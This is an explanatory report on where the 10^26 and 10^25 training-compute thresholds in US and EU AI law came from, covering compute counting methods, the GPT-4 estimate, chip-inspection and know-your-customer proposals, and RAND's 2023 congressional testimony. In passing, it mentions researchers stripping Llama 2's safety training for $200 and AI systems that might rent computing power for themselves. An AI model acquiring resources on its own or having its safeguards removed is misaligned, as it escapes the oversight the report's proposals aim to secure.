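# Where the training-compute thresholds in AI law came from: 10^26 operations in the United States and 10^25 in the European Union

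## What training compute is and how it is counted

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes to train an AI model. Researchers use it to compare models, and since 2023 lawmakers have used it too. US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, a model that took more than 10^25 counts as posing systemic risk unless its provider shows otherwise. The exponent is the number of zeros after the 1, so the American threshold is ten times the European one.

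### Work and speed

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them as the computer works through data. This takes an enormous amount of multiplication and addition, mostly on numbers with a decimal point. Computer scientists call one such calculation a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, define training compute as the total number of operations required to train a model. They leave open whether these are floating-point or integer (whole-number) operations, because the hardware may change. The US order covers both kinds, so its unit is "operations", while the European unit is FLOP.

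FLOP, an amount of work, is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, the number of operations a chip performs each second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, likens the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled. In an example from Heim and Koessler, Nvidia's A100 chip has a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s and would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed. One A100 would need about 10,000 years to reach 10^26 FLOP.

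Totals also depend on counting conventions. Many estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation with a database of more than 3,700 models. Chips often carry out a multiplication and an addition as a single instruction, which *Estimation*, the documentation for that database, counts as two FLOP. Some software counts it as one, which halves the total. Chips can also store each number in 32, 16 or 8 bits and generally run faster on the shorter formats, but Epoch AI counts an operation the same in every format.

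### Counting from the model

There are two main ways to arrive at a total. The first needs only the size of the model and the amount of data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Before training, developers split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model trains on the same text twice, the tokens in that text count twice.

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* derives the 6 by counting the operations in the two halves of a training step. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction, and each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which is two operations. In the backward pass, the computer works out how to correct the parameters. Each layer needs two calculations, one for its own parameters and one to pass the error back to the layer before, and each takes about as many operations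 as that layer's forward pass. The backward pass therefore adds four operations per parameter per token, for a total of six.

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. (Matuschak's personal notes, *GPT-4* (2023), list 3.1 × 10^23.) That is about one thirtieth of the European threshold and one three-hundredth of the American one. A model of the same size would have to train on about 9.5 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, and on about 95 trillion to reach 10^26.

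The formula is a rule of thumb that works best for large "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token. Many developers now build mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for any one token, so the count should include only the active ones. The formula can also be inaccurate for small models. Epoch AI counted the operations of the original transformer of 2017 (the design behind today's language models) layer by layer and got 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. The formula gives about 9.5 × 10^18, which is more than a third too high, mainly because a large share of that model's parameters are in a lookup table for words, and looking up a word takes no arithmetic.

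### Counting from the machines

The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's advertised top speed that a training run achieves. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as the usual range for large runs. In one of its worked examples, iGPT-L, a version of OpenAI's ImageGPT model from 2020, took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on a single V100, an older Nvidia chip. At the chip's top speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 30%, this comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

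Epoch AI prefers to count from the model when it has the details, because the hardware method usually requires guessing utilisation. The European Commission (2025) describes both methods in an annex to its guidelines on the AI Act, and according to PPC Land, a trade news site, a provider may use either as long as the result is accurate to within 30%. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, discusses comparing the two results as a way to check a developer's declared total.

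Outsiders often lack the inputs for either method. In those cases, Epoch AI estimates training compute from test scores. It plots scores against compute for models whose totals it knows, then finds the total that matches the new model's scores. When Epoch AI tried this on models with known totals, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 operations, but the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25, which would incorrectly place it above the European threshold.

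### The two numbers in machine time and money

The hardware formula can also be used to estimate how much hardware a given total requires. Such estimates usually use the H100, the Nvidia chip that followed the A100. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the chip industry, puts the peak speed of 100,000 H100s at 99 × 10^18 FLOP/s in 16-bit format, or roughly 10^15 per chip. At an assumed utilisation of 40%, one H100 performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, or 1.44 × 10^18 an hour. So 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours and 10^25 take about 7 million. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would reach the US threshold in 29 days and the EU threshold in three.

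Epoch AI has used a range of $1.50 to $3 for an hour on an H100, with $2 as the general industry rate. Across that range, 10^26 operations would cost $104 million to $208 million, and 10^25 would cost a tenth of that.

Other published conversions are lower, mostly because they assume faster arithmetic. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark assumed 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and got a cost of about $69 million for 10^26. He then multiplied this by 1.5 to allow for bugs and cluster failures, giving $104 million. Heim and Koessler give $70 million at $1.80 per chip-hour. That is about 39 million chip-hours, so they too must have assumed more speed per chip than 16-bit arithmetic provides at 40% utilization.

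| Assumptions | Chip-hours for 10^26 | Cost of 10^26 | Cost of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit, 40% utilisation, $1.50–$3 an hour | 69 million | $104–208 million | $10–21 million |
| Clark: H100, 8-bit, 40% utilisation, $2 an hour | 35 million | $69 million | $6.9 million |
| Clark: A100, 16-bit, 60% utilisation, $0.80 an hour | about 150 million | $119 million | about $12 million |
| Heim and Koessler: H100, $1.80 an hour | about 39 million (implied) | $70 million | $7 million |

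The figures in the table cover only chip rental for one successful run. They exclude salaries, earlier experiments and Clark's allowance for failures. They also go out of date quickly. Heim and Koessler cite research in which the number of operations a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubled every 2.1 years.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is an empirical formula that relates a model's prediction error to its parameters, training data and training compute. Researchers call this error "loss" and usually measure it on text the model did not see in training. When they plotted the loss of many models of different sizes, it fell along a smooth curve as compute rose. A developer could therefore train a few small models, extend the curve, and predict the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it. Models with lower loss also tended to do better on exams and practical tasks. Since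 developers know roughly how much compute a training run will use before it begins, the planned total came to look like a forecast of the finished model's abilities.

Training compute predicts a model's loss better than it predicts particular skills. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that during the development of GPT-3, the early, smaller models scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, and then performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Algorithmic efficiency also improves, so reaching a given level of performance takes less compute over time. The same article cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. A curve fitted to one year's methods will therefore understate what the same compute can achieve a few years later.

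### The estimate for GPT-4

People most often compare both thresholds with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, seven months before the US order. OpenAI did not publish the model's training compute, so people generally use Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is about twice the EU threshold and a fifth of the US one.

Epoch AI made the estimate with the hardware method, using second-hand reports about the chips and the length of the run. SemiAnalysis gives almost the same total, 2.15 × 10^25, based on about 20,000 A100s running for 90 to 100 days. An earlier account from the same newsletter, reposted by the investment platform LongPort (2023) in July 2023, gives the same total and duration but about 25,000 chips, with utilisation of 32% or more and a cost of $63 million. Either chip count could produce the total, since 25,000 chips implies a utilisation of about 34% and 20,000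 implies about 42%. But the counts differ by about 5,000 chips, so at least one of them is wrong.

Unofficial figures for the model also include its size, about 280 billion active parameters, and its training data, about 13 trillion tokens. Under the 6 × parameters × tokens rule, these give 2.2 × 10^25 operations. The match with the earlier estimate is weak confirmation, because both seem to come from the same leak.

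Epoch AI sorts its entries into three grades of confidence and uses GPT-4 as its example of the lowest, "Speculative", which means the estimate could be off by a factor of 31 in either direction. Taken literally, that gives a range from 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 operations, which includes both thresholds. The grade reflects whichever is least certain of a model's compute, parameters and data, so it may overstate the doubt about compute alone. In its list of models above 10^25, Epoch AI labels the same figure "Low-precision". If the leaked reports are broadly right, the range is much narrower. Assuming 20,000 to 25,000 chips, 90 to 100 days and 30–50% utilisation, the total is between 1.5 and 3.4 × 10^25, which would put GPT-4 above the European threshold and far below the American one.

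A run of this size has since become routine. At 16-bit precision, 40% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, GPT-4's training compute would cost about $30 million on H100s. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta, the largest data centre at the time, could complete 23 such runs a month, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). At that rate, the site would perform 10^26 operations in about six days.

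### Pre-training and post-training

Developers train a large language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, which gives it general knowledge and the ability to write. Post-training is everything developers do to the model afterwards to make it more useful or better behaved. It includes fine-tuning on smaller sets of chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Since late 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning heavily to teach models to reason through a problem at length before answering.

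Until recently, it hardly mattered whether a total included post-training. Most language models then used about 100 times more compute in pre-training than in post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning usually took around 1% of pre-training compute, and 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Reasoning training has increased post-training's share. Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning for the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek R1-Zero used a fifth as much compute as pre-training its underlying model. It also found that compute for reasoning training was growing roughly tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year.

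Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training. If post-training adds 1%, the total is about 9.1 × 10^24, which is still below the 10^25 threshold. If post-training adds 20%, the total is 1.08 × 10^25, and the model exceeds the threshold only if post-training counts.

Other computation is harder to classify. Developers increasingly train models on text written by another model, and generating this synthetic data took about 25% of the pre-training budget for Microsoft's phi-4. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a large one, and one could argue for adding some of the large model's training compute to the small one's total. Most estimates exclude both kinds of compute, along with test runs before the final training run. Even Epoch AI is not fully consistent. Its database documentation lists fine-tuning compute in a separate column, while its newsletter describes its totals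 as the sum of pre-training and post-training compute.

Counting post-training compute also affects how well the scaling laws apply. Heim and Koessler point out that researchers fitted those laws to pre-training compute alone, so a total that includes both is a different quantity from the one in the formula.

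## How researchers came to treat computing power as something governments could regulate

Researchers measured training compute for years before anyone wrote it into law, at first to track how fast AI was growing. Others noticed that the chips behind this growth are physical goods made by a handful of companies, so a government could count them and decide who gets them. By October 2023 there were detailed proposals for inspecting chips and for requiring cloud companies to check their customers. These proposals covered the obligations at length but included much less about how much compute should trigger them.

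### Measuring the growth of training runs

OpenAI's *AI and compute*, a May 2018 blog post, estimated the compute used to train 15 well-known AI systems. The compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017, took about 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. If compute had doubled every two years, as Moore's law would suggest, the increase would have been about sevenfold.

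OpenAI said it studied compute because it is "unusually quantifiable", whereas algorithms and data, which also drive progress in AI, are hard to track. It counted the total operations used to train a single model, rather than the speed of a chip or the capacity of a data centre, because it thought this total was the most likely to correlate with how powerful the best models are. American and European lawmakers later chose the same measure.

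OpenAI's estimates were rough. It used the two counting methods described above and compared the results where it could. For AlexNet, both methods gave about 5 × 10^17 operations, but in general OpenAI claimed accuracy only to within a factor of two or three. An error of that size matters little on a chart that covers many orders of magnitude, but it could easily put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold.

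The post urged people to start work on safety and malicious use but made no requests of AI developers. A later addendum advised governments to fund academic research, because some kinds of AI research were becoming too expensive for universities. Two months after the post, Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that the trend would not last, because experiments growing at this rate would soon become unaffordable.

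Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) found slower growth using a larger dataset. Their paper, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, covered 123 notable systems going back to 1952. Training compute doubled about every 21 months until 2010 and about every six months after that. From late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, they also saw a separate group of much larger models from big companies, whose compute doubled about every ten months. They were cautious about this last result because it rested on only 16 models, which they had grouped by intuition before finding a statistical test to justify the choice.

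The difference between these rates affects how soon the largest models would reach a fixed threshold. The trend for large models ended at about 8 × 10^23 FLOP in early 2022, and 10^26 is 125 times higher, or about seven doublings. The largest models would reach 10^26 in two years at OpenAI's rate and in nearly six at the ten-month rate.

### Chips as a point of control

The case for regulating hardware is slightly older than OpenAI's post. In *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2018), Hwang, then a research affiliate at the MIT Media Lab, complained that reports on AI noted only that computing power had grown, and ignored who made the chips and where. He argued that hardware production is more centralised than software or data, easier to monitor and less able to evade regulation. He expected voluntary principles for AI developers to become harder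 to enforce as more people gained access to the technology, which would make control over hardware more useful.

The tools Hwang listed were mostly ones governments already had. Export controls would restrict where chip companies could sell, and industrial policy could build a domestic chip industry or secure a supply of chips for companies and public bodies. New regulations might also set standards for the chips that run finished models. None of these tools required developers to report training runs. Hwang also warned that the opportunity might be temporary, since new methods could reduce the need for computing power, and fear of losing access to chips would encourage people to look for such methods.

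Meanwhile, other researchers were interested in what governments could learn about AI companies. In 2020, Miles Brundage and colleagues wrote about ways to verify developers' claims, including better measurement of compute. In 2021, Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark urged governments to monitor AI development themselves.

In October 2022 the United States used one of Hwang's tools when it barred sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, describe such controls as necessarily blunt, because the exporter can't take back a chip or control its use once it has left the country. The controls also didn't stop Chinese companies from renting the same chips over the internet. Most of the 2023 proposals tried to address one or both of these problems.

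### Inspecting chips and training records

The most technical proposal came from Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist at Harvard. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) asked how a government could check that nobody had trained a forbidden model. (Chinchilla is a DeepMind language model.) Training a useful model and training a harmful one look the same from the outside, since both need the same hardware. His precedent was the international inspection of nuclear facilities, because the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs.

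His system, published in March 2023, would give several parties new work:

1. Chip owners would run firmware that occasionally saves a copy of part of the model in the chip's memory. The copy acts as a fingerprint of the training on that chip.
2. Developers would keep a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips. For each fingerprint, the developer would have to produce the matching transcript, and the two sides would check that retraining from it would really have led to that fingerprint.
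4. Countries that produce chips would keep track of every one, so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

Inspectors could check just a sample of chips because a large run leaves traces on many of them. Suppose a forbidden run used a tenth of a company's chips, and any one of those chips would reveal it. An inspector who examined 44 chips at random would have a 99% chance of catching it, even if the company owned a hundred thousand. (The chance of missing it is 0.9^44, or about 1%.) Both sides would use hashes, short codes computed from the files, so the company would not have to reveal its data or its model.

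The system could enforce many kinds of government rule, such as requirements that developers report large runs, get approval before starting them, or give the finished model safety training. Shavit listed total training compute first among the things an inspector could establish, but his example of a rule did not specify a number and applied to models trained with more than "X FLOPs". He thought the threshold should depend on the resulting capabilities, which he said scaling laws could not yet predict reliably. He left finding a principled way to choose a threshold to future research, and the US order set one seven months later.

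Shavit acknowledged other gaps. Companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the security features his firmware needs. The system would not detect small training runs, and if someone broke the rules and trained a model, others could copy it without leaving a trace. Parts of the scheme also required solutions to unsolved problems in computer science, so no government could have adopted it in 2023.

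### Checking who rents computing power

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a step governments could take much sooner, which was to require companies that rent out large amounts of computing power to verify who their customers are, as banks must under know-your-customer rules. They noted that Microsoft and other researchers had already suggested this, and that American cloud companies were not then required to check who was using their most advanced chips.

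Cloud companies would do most of the work. They would verify the identity of any customer using more than a certain amount of compute, look for signs of fraud and keep records. If a customer matched a profile that the government considered high-risk, the company would have to report it, and the government could order the company to cut the customer off. Egan and Heim thought the great advantage of cloud access over chip sales was that a provider can switch off a service at any moment. For the same reason, they opposed a complete ban on Chinese use of American cloud services, which they thought would also take business away from American firms and push China to build its own capacity. The identity checks would also cover AI systems that try to rent computers for themselves.

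The Department of Commerce would need staff to design and enforce the scheme. Egan and Heim recommended that the government and industry set the threshold together. They wanted it defined in total operations, because cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour and can convert those hours into operations. Providers would have to cooperate, since a customer could otherwise split a large job between two of them and stay under the limit at both. The threshold would also have to be "dynamic", with regular reviews to keep up with more efficient training methods.

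Egan and Heim also foresaw that lawmakers might use compute to decide which models to regulate. A cloud company could then notice a customer approaching the threshold before the model was finished. This would work only for developers who rent computing power. Google and Meta own their data centres, and Egan and Heim left open whether such companies should have to monitor and record their own use.

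Tim Fist, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, was working on the same gap. In 2023 he wrote *Chinese Firms Are Evading Chip Controls* with Heim and the journalist Jordan Schneider. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists the article among several works that had proposed know-your-customer checks before the US order adopted them. It also cites Fist and Erich Grunewald, along with Shavit, for a plan to track the chips themselves. Manufacturers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer of an AI chip to a central register, which auditors could use to find out who was responsible for a missing chip.

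As Sastry and colleagues describe them, neither plan sets a numerical threshold for training compute or would require an American developer to report a training run. Fist also wrote with people from other organisations, so these works are weak evidence of what CNAS wanted as an institution. The projections of future training compute that CNAS published in March 2024 came too late to influence the order.

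### The four properties of compute

The fullest statement of the argument appeared in February 2024, when 19 authors from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities published the paper by Sastry and colleagues. It rests on two claims: that the most capable models need enormous amounts of compute, and that governments can control compute more easily than anything else that goes into a model. For the second, Sastry and colleagues give four reasons. Compute is detectable, excludable (an owner can keep others from using it) and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated. They rate the other ingredients of AI in the same way:

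| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are the authors' judgements, and compute does not deserve all four equally.

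A data centre used for a large training run is hard to hide because the run needs thousands of chips in one place, with power and cooling to match. For example, a cluster of 20,000 H100s that Amazon had announced would draw more than 25 megawatts for the computers alone. Sastry and colleagues mention that an owner could still put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site. A bigger difficulty is that finding a building doesn't reveal what the computers inside it are doing. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could perform 10^26 operations in about six days, so an observer could know all about the site and still miss a run of that size.

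Computing power is **excludable**, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop other people from using it. Two people also cannot use the same computing power at once, whereas anyone can copy information once it is out. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the RSA encryption algorithm, which the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s. Excludability is strongest for chips in the cloud and much weaker for chips already exported or smuggled. It also ends when training does, because a finished model is information and can be copied.

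Computing power is quantifiable in that anyone with access to chips can count them and look up their speed, whereas there is no good way to count talent. But legal thresholds use the compute that went into a particular model, which Sastry and colleagues distinguish from a computer's capacity. They admit that developers have no fully standardised way of measuring that compute. They also describe computing power as easy to verify, which is true of a chip's specifications, but checking a developer's figure for a training run may require something like Shavit's transcripts, which nobody had shown to work at scale.

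The supply chain for advanced chips is concentrated in a few companies. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the market for making other companies' most advanced chips, and Samsung had the rest. Both depended on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for the graphics chips used in data centres. A few governments could therefore restrict the world's supply, as the export controls of 2022 showed. Sastry and colleagues accept that this could change, since restrictions give China more reason to build its own supply chain.

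A rule that makes developers report their own training runs requires only that they can count operations and that the count gives some indication of risk. The other properties matter when a developer lies or refuses to cooperate. The four properties therefore support using compute for enforcement more than they support any particular threshold.

Sastry and colleagues also explain why they would regulate training, when most product laws deal with sale and use. Thieves can steal a trained model or its developer can publish it, and running a copy takes far less compute than training the model. Once copies have spread, a regulator would have to find every one, whereas training takes place in one or a few large data centres.

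Some of the measures the researchers discuss go well beyond reporting. Chipmakers could limit how fast chips communicate with others outside an approved group, which would make it hard to assemble a large cluster. They could also design chips to slow down or stop unless the government renews a built-in licence. In the most extreme version, a very large run could start only after several parties had approved it with digital signatures, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock. The researchers call these ideas speculative and disagree about which of them, if any, would be desirable.

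### The risks

Sastry and colleagues spend a large part of their paper on what could go wrong with regulating compute. Reports to a regulator would contain trade secrets from every leading developer, making the regulator an attractive target for spies. An employee who left the regulator for a company could also take valuable knowledge along. Control over compute would give a government power over an important part of the economy, and large companies might try to turn that power against their competitors.

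Two of their other concerns are about keeping the threshold fixed. As training budgets grow, a limit that once applied to a few giant companies will cover a large part of the industry. As algorithms improve, developers will be able to reach the same capabilities with fewer operations, so models that would once have exceeded the limit will fall below it. Raising the threshold would address the first problem but worsen the second. Sastry and colleagues reply that better methods also help whoever has the most compute, so the most capable models should still come from a small number of very large runs. That is a good argument for watching the leading developers, but it doesn't address the risk if danger begins at a fixed level of ability that models trained with less compute later reach.

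Some models may be dangerous even though they took little compute to train. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human expert, took fewer than 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of the estimate for GPT-4. AlphaFold 2 is beneficial, but it shows how capable a specialised model can be with little compute. Changes after training can take even less. Researchers spent $200 and used a single chip to remove the safety training from a version of Llama 2, a model that Meta had released publicly.

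To limit the harm to ordinary users, Sastry and colleagues would exempt consumer hardware and small-scale computing. They estimate that AI chips for data centres made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022. They also argue that the order's threshold was far out of reach for universities and start-ups, because 10^26 operations would cost at least $100 million to rent. Their supporting calculation, however, starts from GPT-4's estimated 2 × 10^25 operations. With the same prices and utilisation, 10^26 would cost about $520 million, so the point is stronger than they made it. (They used a price of $5.60 per chip-hour, well above the $1.50 to $3 used earlier.)

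### What came before the order and what came after

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The table shows what each work would have required and whether it gave an amount of training compute.

| Date | Work | What it would have required | Amount of training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | Hwang | Chip companies obey export controls and new hardware standards | None attached to these tools |
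| May 2018 | OpenAI | Nothing from developers; later, more public funding for research | Measurements only |
| February 2022 | Sevilla and colleagues | Nothing | Measurements only |
| March 2023 | Shavit | Chip owners log activity, developers keep transcripts, inspectors take samples | A placeholder, "X FLOPs" |
| 2023, before the order | Fist, Heim and Schneider | Cloud companies identify their customers | None in Sastry and colleagues' account |
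| October 2023 | Egan and Heim | Cloud companies identify large customers, keep records and report high-risk ones | Left to government and industry |
| 30 October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | Developers report large training runs | 10^26 operations |
| February 2024 | Sastry and colleagues | A range of options, including reports from developers and cloud companies | The order's 10^26, which they describe but do not derive |

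Publication dates are only a rough guide to influence. Egan and Heim's paper came out in the same month as the order, so it is unlikely to have shaped the text unless officials had seen its ideas earlier. They may well have, since Microsoft had already called publicly for know-your-customer rules. The paper by Sastry and colleagues appeared more than three months after the order and discusses it at length, but at least part of it must have existed well before the order, because Shavit cited it as "concurrent work" in March 2023.

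The people involved also overlapped. Girish Sastry worked on the addendum to OpenAI's 2018 analysis, and Heim helped build the 2022 dataset before he wrote about cloud companies. Sevilla and colleagues thank Sastry, Clark and several other people who later wrote about AI governance. Ideas could easily have spread through this group long before they appeared in print, although that does not prove that any of them reached the White House. The group's general case for regulating compute did not lead to 10^26 or any other particular figure. RAND's testimony to Congress and a paper on frontier AI regulation, both from 2023, did contain figures, and the paper gave 10^26 as an example.

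## RAND's testimony to Congress in 2023, which put numbers on a reporting duty

RAND, a non-profit research organisation in California, has advised the US government on security since the late 1940s. In 2023 it ran three research centres for the Department of Defense and one for the Department of Homeland Security. Its president, Jason Matheny, had worked on technology and security in the White House and headed IARPA, which develops advanced technology for the US intelligence agencies. He testified to Congress about AI in March, April and June 2023. Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had also worked in the White House, testified in September.

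The RAND witnesses' written statements are about three pages each and are mostly numbered recommendations. Each carries a notice that the opinions are the witness's own and that the testimony is not a research publication. The witnesses therefore did not have to show how they arrived at their figures, and they mostly left that explanation out.

### The four statements

| Date (2023) | Witness and audience | Proposed duty | Clusters | Training runs | Models |
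|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March | Matheny, Senate homeland security committee | Consider tracking AI hardware and its use | No number | No number | No number |
| 19 April | Matheny, Senate armed services subcommittee | Companies report to the government | Over 1,000 AI chips | Over 10^27 bit operations | Over 100 billion parameters |
| 22 June | Matheny, House science committee | Companies report to the government | Over 1,000 AI chips | Over 10^26 operations | Over 100 billion parameters |
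| 19 September | Alstott, Senate homeland security subcommittee | Reports on clusters; security and outside assessment for the largest models | Over 10,000 advanced AI chips | Over 10^26 operations | No number |

In his March testimony, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, Matheny (2023) advised the government to treat high-performance AI hardware as critical infrastructure that others could steal or subvert. He asked senators to consider requirements for tracking where the hardware went and how its owners used it. His proposal resembled other researchers' ideas for chip registers at the time, and it did not single out any size of training run.

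Six weeks later, Matheny (2023) gave numbers in *Artificial Intelligence*. He proposed using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence, to make companies report "the development or distribution" of large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. He introduced his three figures with "e.g.", so they were examples of what "large" might mean.

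He listed this among measures to keep advanced AI away from "bad actors", next to export controls on chips and identity checks on cloud customers. In an overview of the same testimony, Matheny explained that he feared new cyber weapons and bioweapons, and that the dangerous models would most likely be stolen from the United States or built with American chips. Reports from American companies would tell the government that such models existed, which it would have to know before it could guard them. Matheny left the figures out of his opening statement to the senators. According to the transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he spoke only of clusters, training runs and models "above a certain size".

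In *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Matheny (2023) repeated the list to the House science committee in June, with 10^26 operations in place of 10^27 bit operations. He left out the Defense Production Act and described the aim more broadly, as preventing "intentional or accidental misuse". This time he also said the number aloud. According to the transcript, the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposed reports on very large clusters, training runs and models, "such as those involving over 10 to the 26th operations". He did not mention chips or parameters, so this was the only threshold in his spoken testimony.

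The committee's chairman, Frank Lucas, then asked Matheny about regulating particular uses of AI instead of its development. Matheny answered that with large general-purpose models, people may not know enough in advance to specify the dangerous uses, so testing before training or release was essential. Another witness, Clément Delangue of the AI company Hugging Face, disagreed and compared AI to software, where he thought it made sense to regulate the final uses and leave the general technology alone. If Matheny was right that the worst uses are hard to foresee, a rule based on a model's size has the advantage that it can apply before anyone has discovered what the model can do. This argument supports having some size threshold, but it would support 10^25 or 10^27 equally well.

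Alstott went further in September in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023). He wanted the government to know about any cluster of more than 10,000 advanced chips, and wanted the cluster's operators to check the identity of customers running very large computations. He used 10^26 operations as the threshold for a different duty, requiring developers to protect models above it from theft during and after training. They would also undergo an independent assessment, which he compared to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches. Assessors would look at the risks before training, at intervals during it and before release, and the government could hold back a model that was not safe enough. His other recommendations included a protected channel for companies to share safety problems and screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

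Alstott also came closest to explaining the number. He described 10^26 operations as "several times larger than any AI system made before", which fits the estimate for GPT-4 of about a fifth of that amount. When he spoke, he gave the comparison without the number, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Advanced Technology* (2023). The comparison shows where the threshold sits relative to existing models, but he did not argue that models become dangerous at five times GPT-4's training compute rather than at two or ten times. He also told the senators that existing models could already help people carry out biological attacks, which on its own would be a reason for a lower threshold.

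Senator Mitt Romney, the subcommittee's senior Republican, told the witnesses that he understood about half of their recommendations and that it was unreasonable to expect senators to turn them into a bill. President Biden signed the executive order six weeks later.

### What a bit operation is

Computers store each number as a string of bits (ones and zeros), and a longer string can hold a more precise number. One operation on 16-bit numbers counts as 16 bit operations, and one on 8-bit numbers counts as eight. Matheny did not define the term in April, but this is the natural reading of it:

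bit operations = operations × bits per number

Converting his April figure into ordinary operations requires dividing it by the number of bits, so the result depends on the numerical format a developer uses.

| Format | 10^27 bit operations, converted | Effect of the June change to 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 3.1 × 10^25 operations | Threshold more than triples |
| 16-bit | 6.25 × 10^25 operations | Threshold rises by 60% |
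| 8-bit | 1.25 × 10^26 operations | Threshold falls by 20% |

The two thresholds are exactly equal for 10-bit numbers, a format developers don't normally use. For 16-bit and 8-bit numbers, the converted figure is 10^26 when rounded to the nearest power of ten. So the June number could be a simplified version of the April one, but it could equally be a new choice made for other reasons. Neither Matheny nor Alstott mentioned this conversion in the four written statements or explained there why the unit had changed.

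(Matheny also answered questions from members in writing after the June hearing. The government's plain-text version of the record omits his answers, so he may have given a reason there.)

The change of unit matters because chips work faster on shorter numbers. An H100 performs twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a developer who switches from 16 to 8 bits reaches a threshold in plain operations in half the time on the same chips. A threshold in bit operations takes roughly the same machine time to reach in either format, because an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one.

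Plain operations are easier to count, however. A training run may use several formats, with short numbers for most of the multiplication and longer ones where small errors would build up. A developer reporting bit operations would have to count each format separately, and the law would have to specify how to count an operation that mixes two of them. Researchers had measured training in plain operations since 2018, so officials could also compare the June threshold directly with published estimates for existing models.

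GPT-4 would have been below the threshold in either unit. If OpenAI trained it with 16-bit numbers, its estimated training compute comes to about 3.4 × 10^26 bit operations, a third of the April threshold.

### Which projects each number would have caught

The three examples in Matheny's list would cover very different numbers of projects. A cluster of 1,000 H100s, working on 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation, would need almost eight years to perform 10^26 operations. The same number of A100s, the chips OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4, would need about 25 years. In a more realistic run of 90 days, 1,000 H100s would perform about 3 × 10^24 operations, or 3% of the threshold.

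At $2 per chip-hour, renting 1,000 H100s for 90 days costs about $4.3 million, while 10^26 operations cost about $139 million on the same assumptions. In March 2024, Clark thought that very few American companies had spent $100 million on one training run, but that many had spent more than $10 million. The chip threshold would therefore have covered companies, and perhaps universities and public laboratories, that were far from training a model with 10^26 operations.

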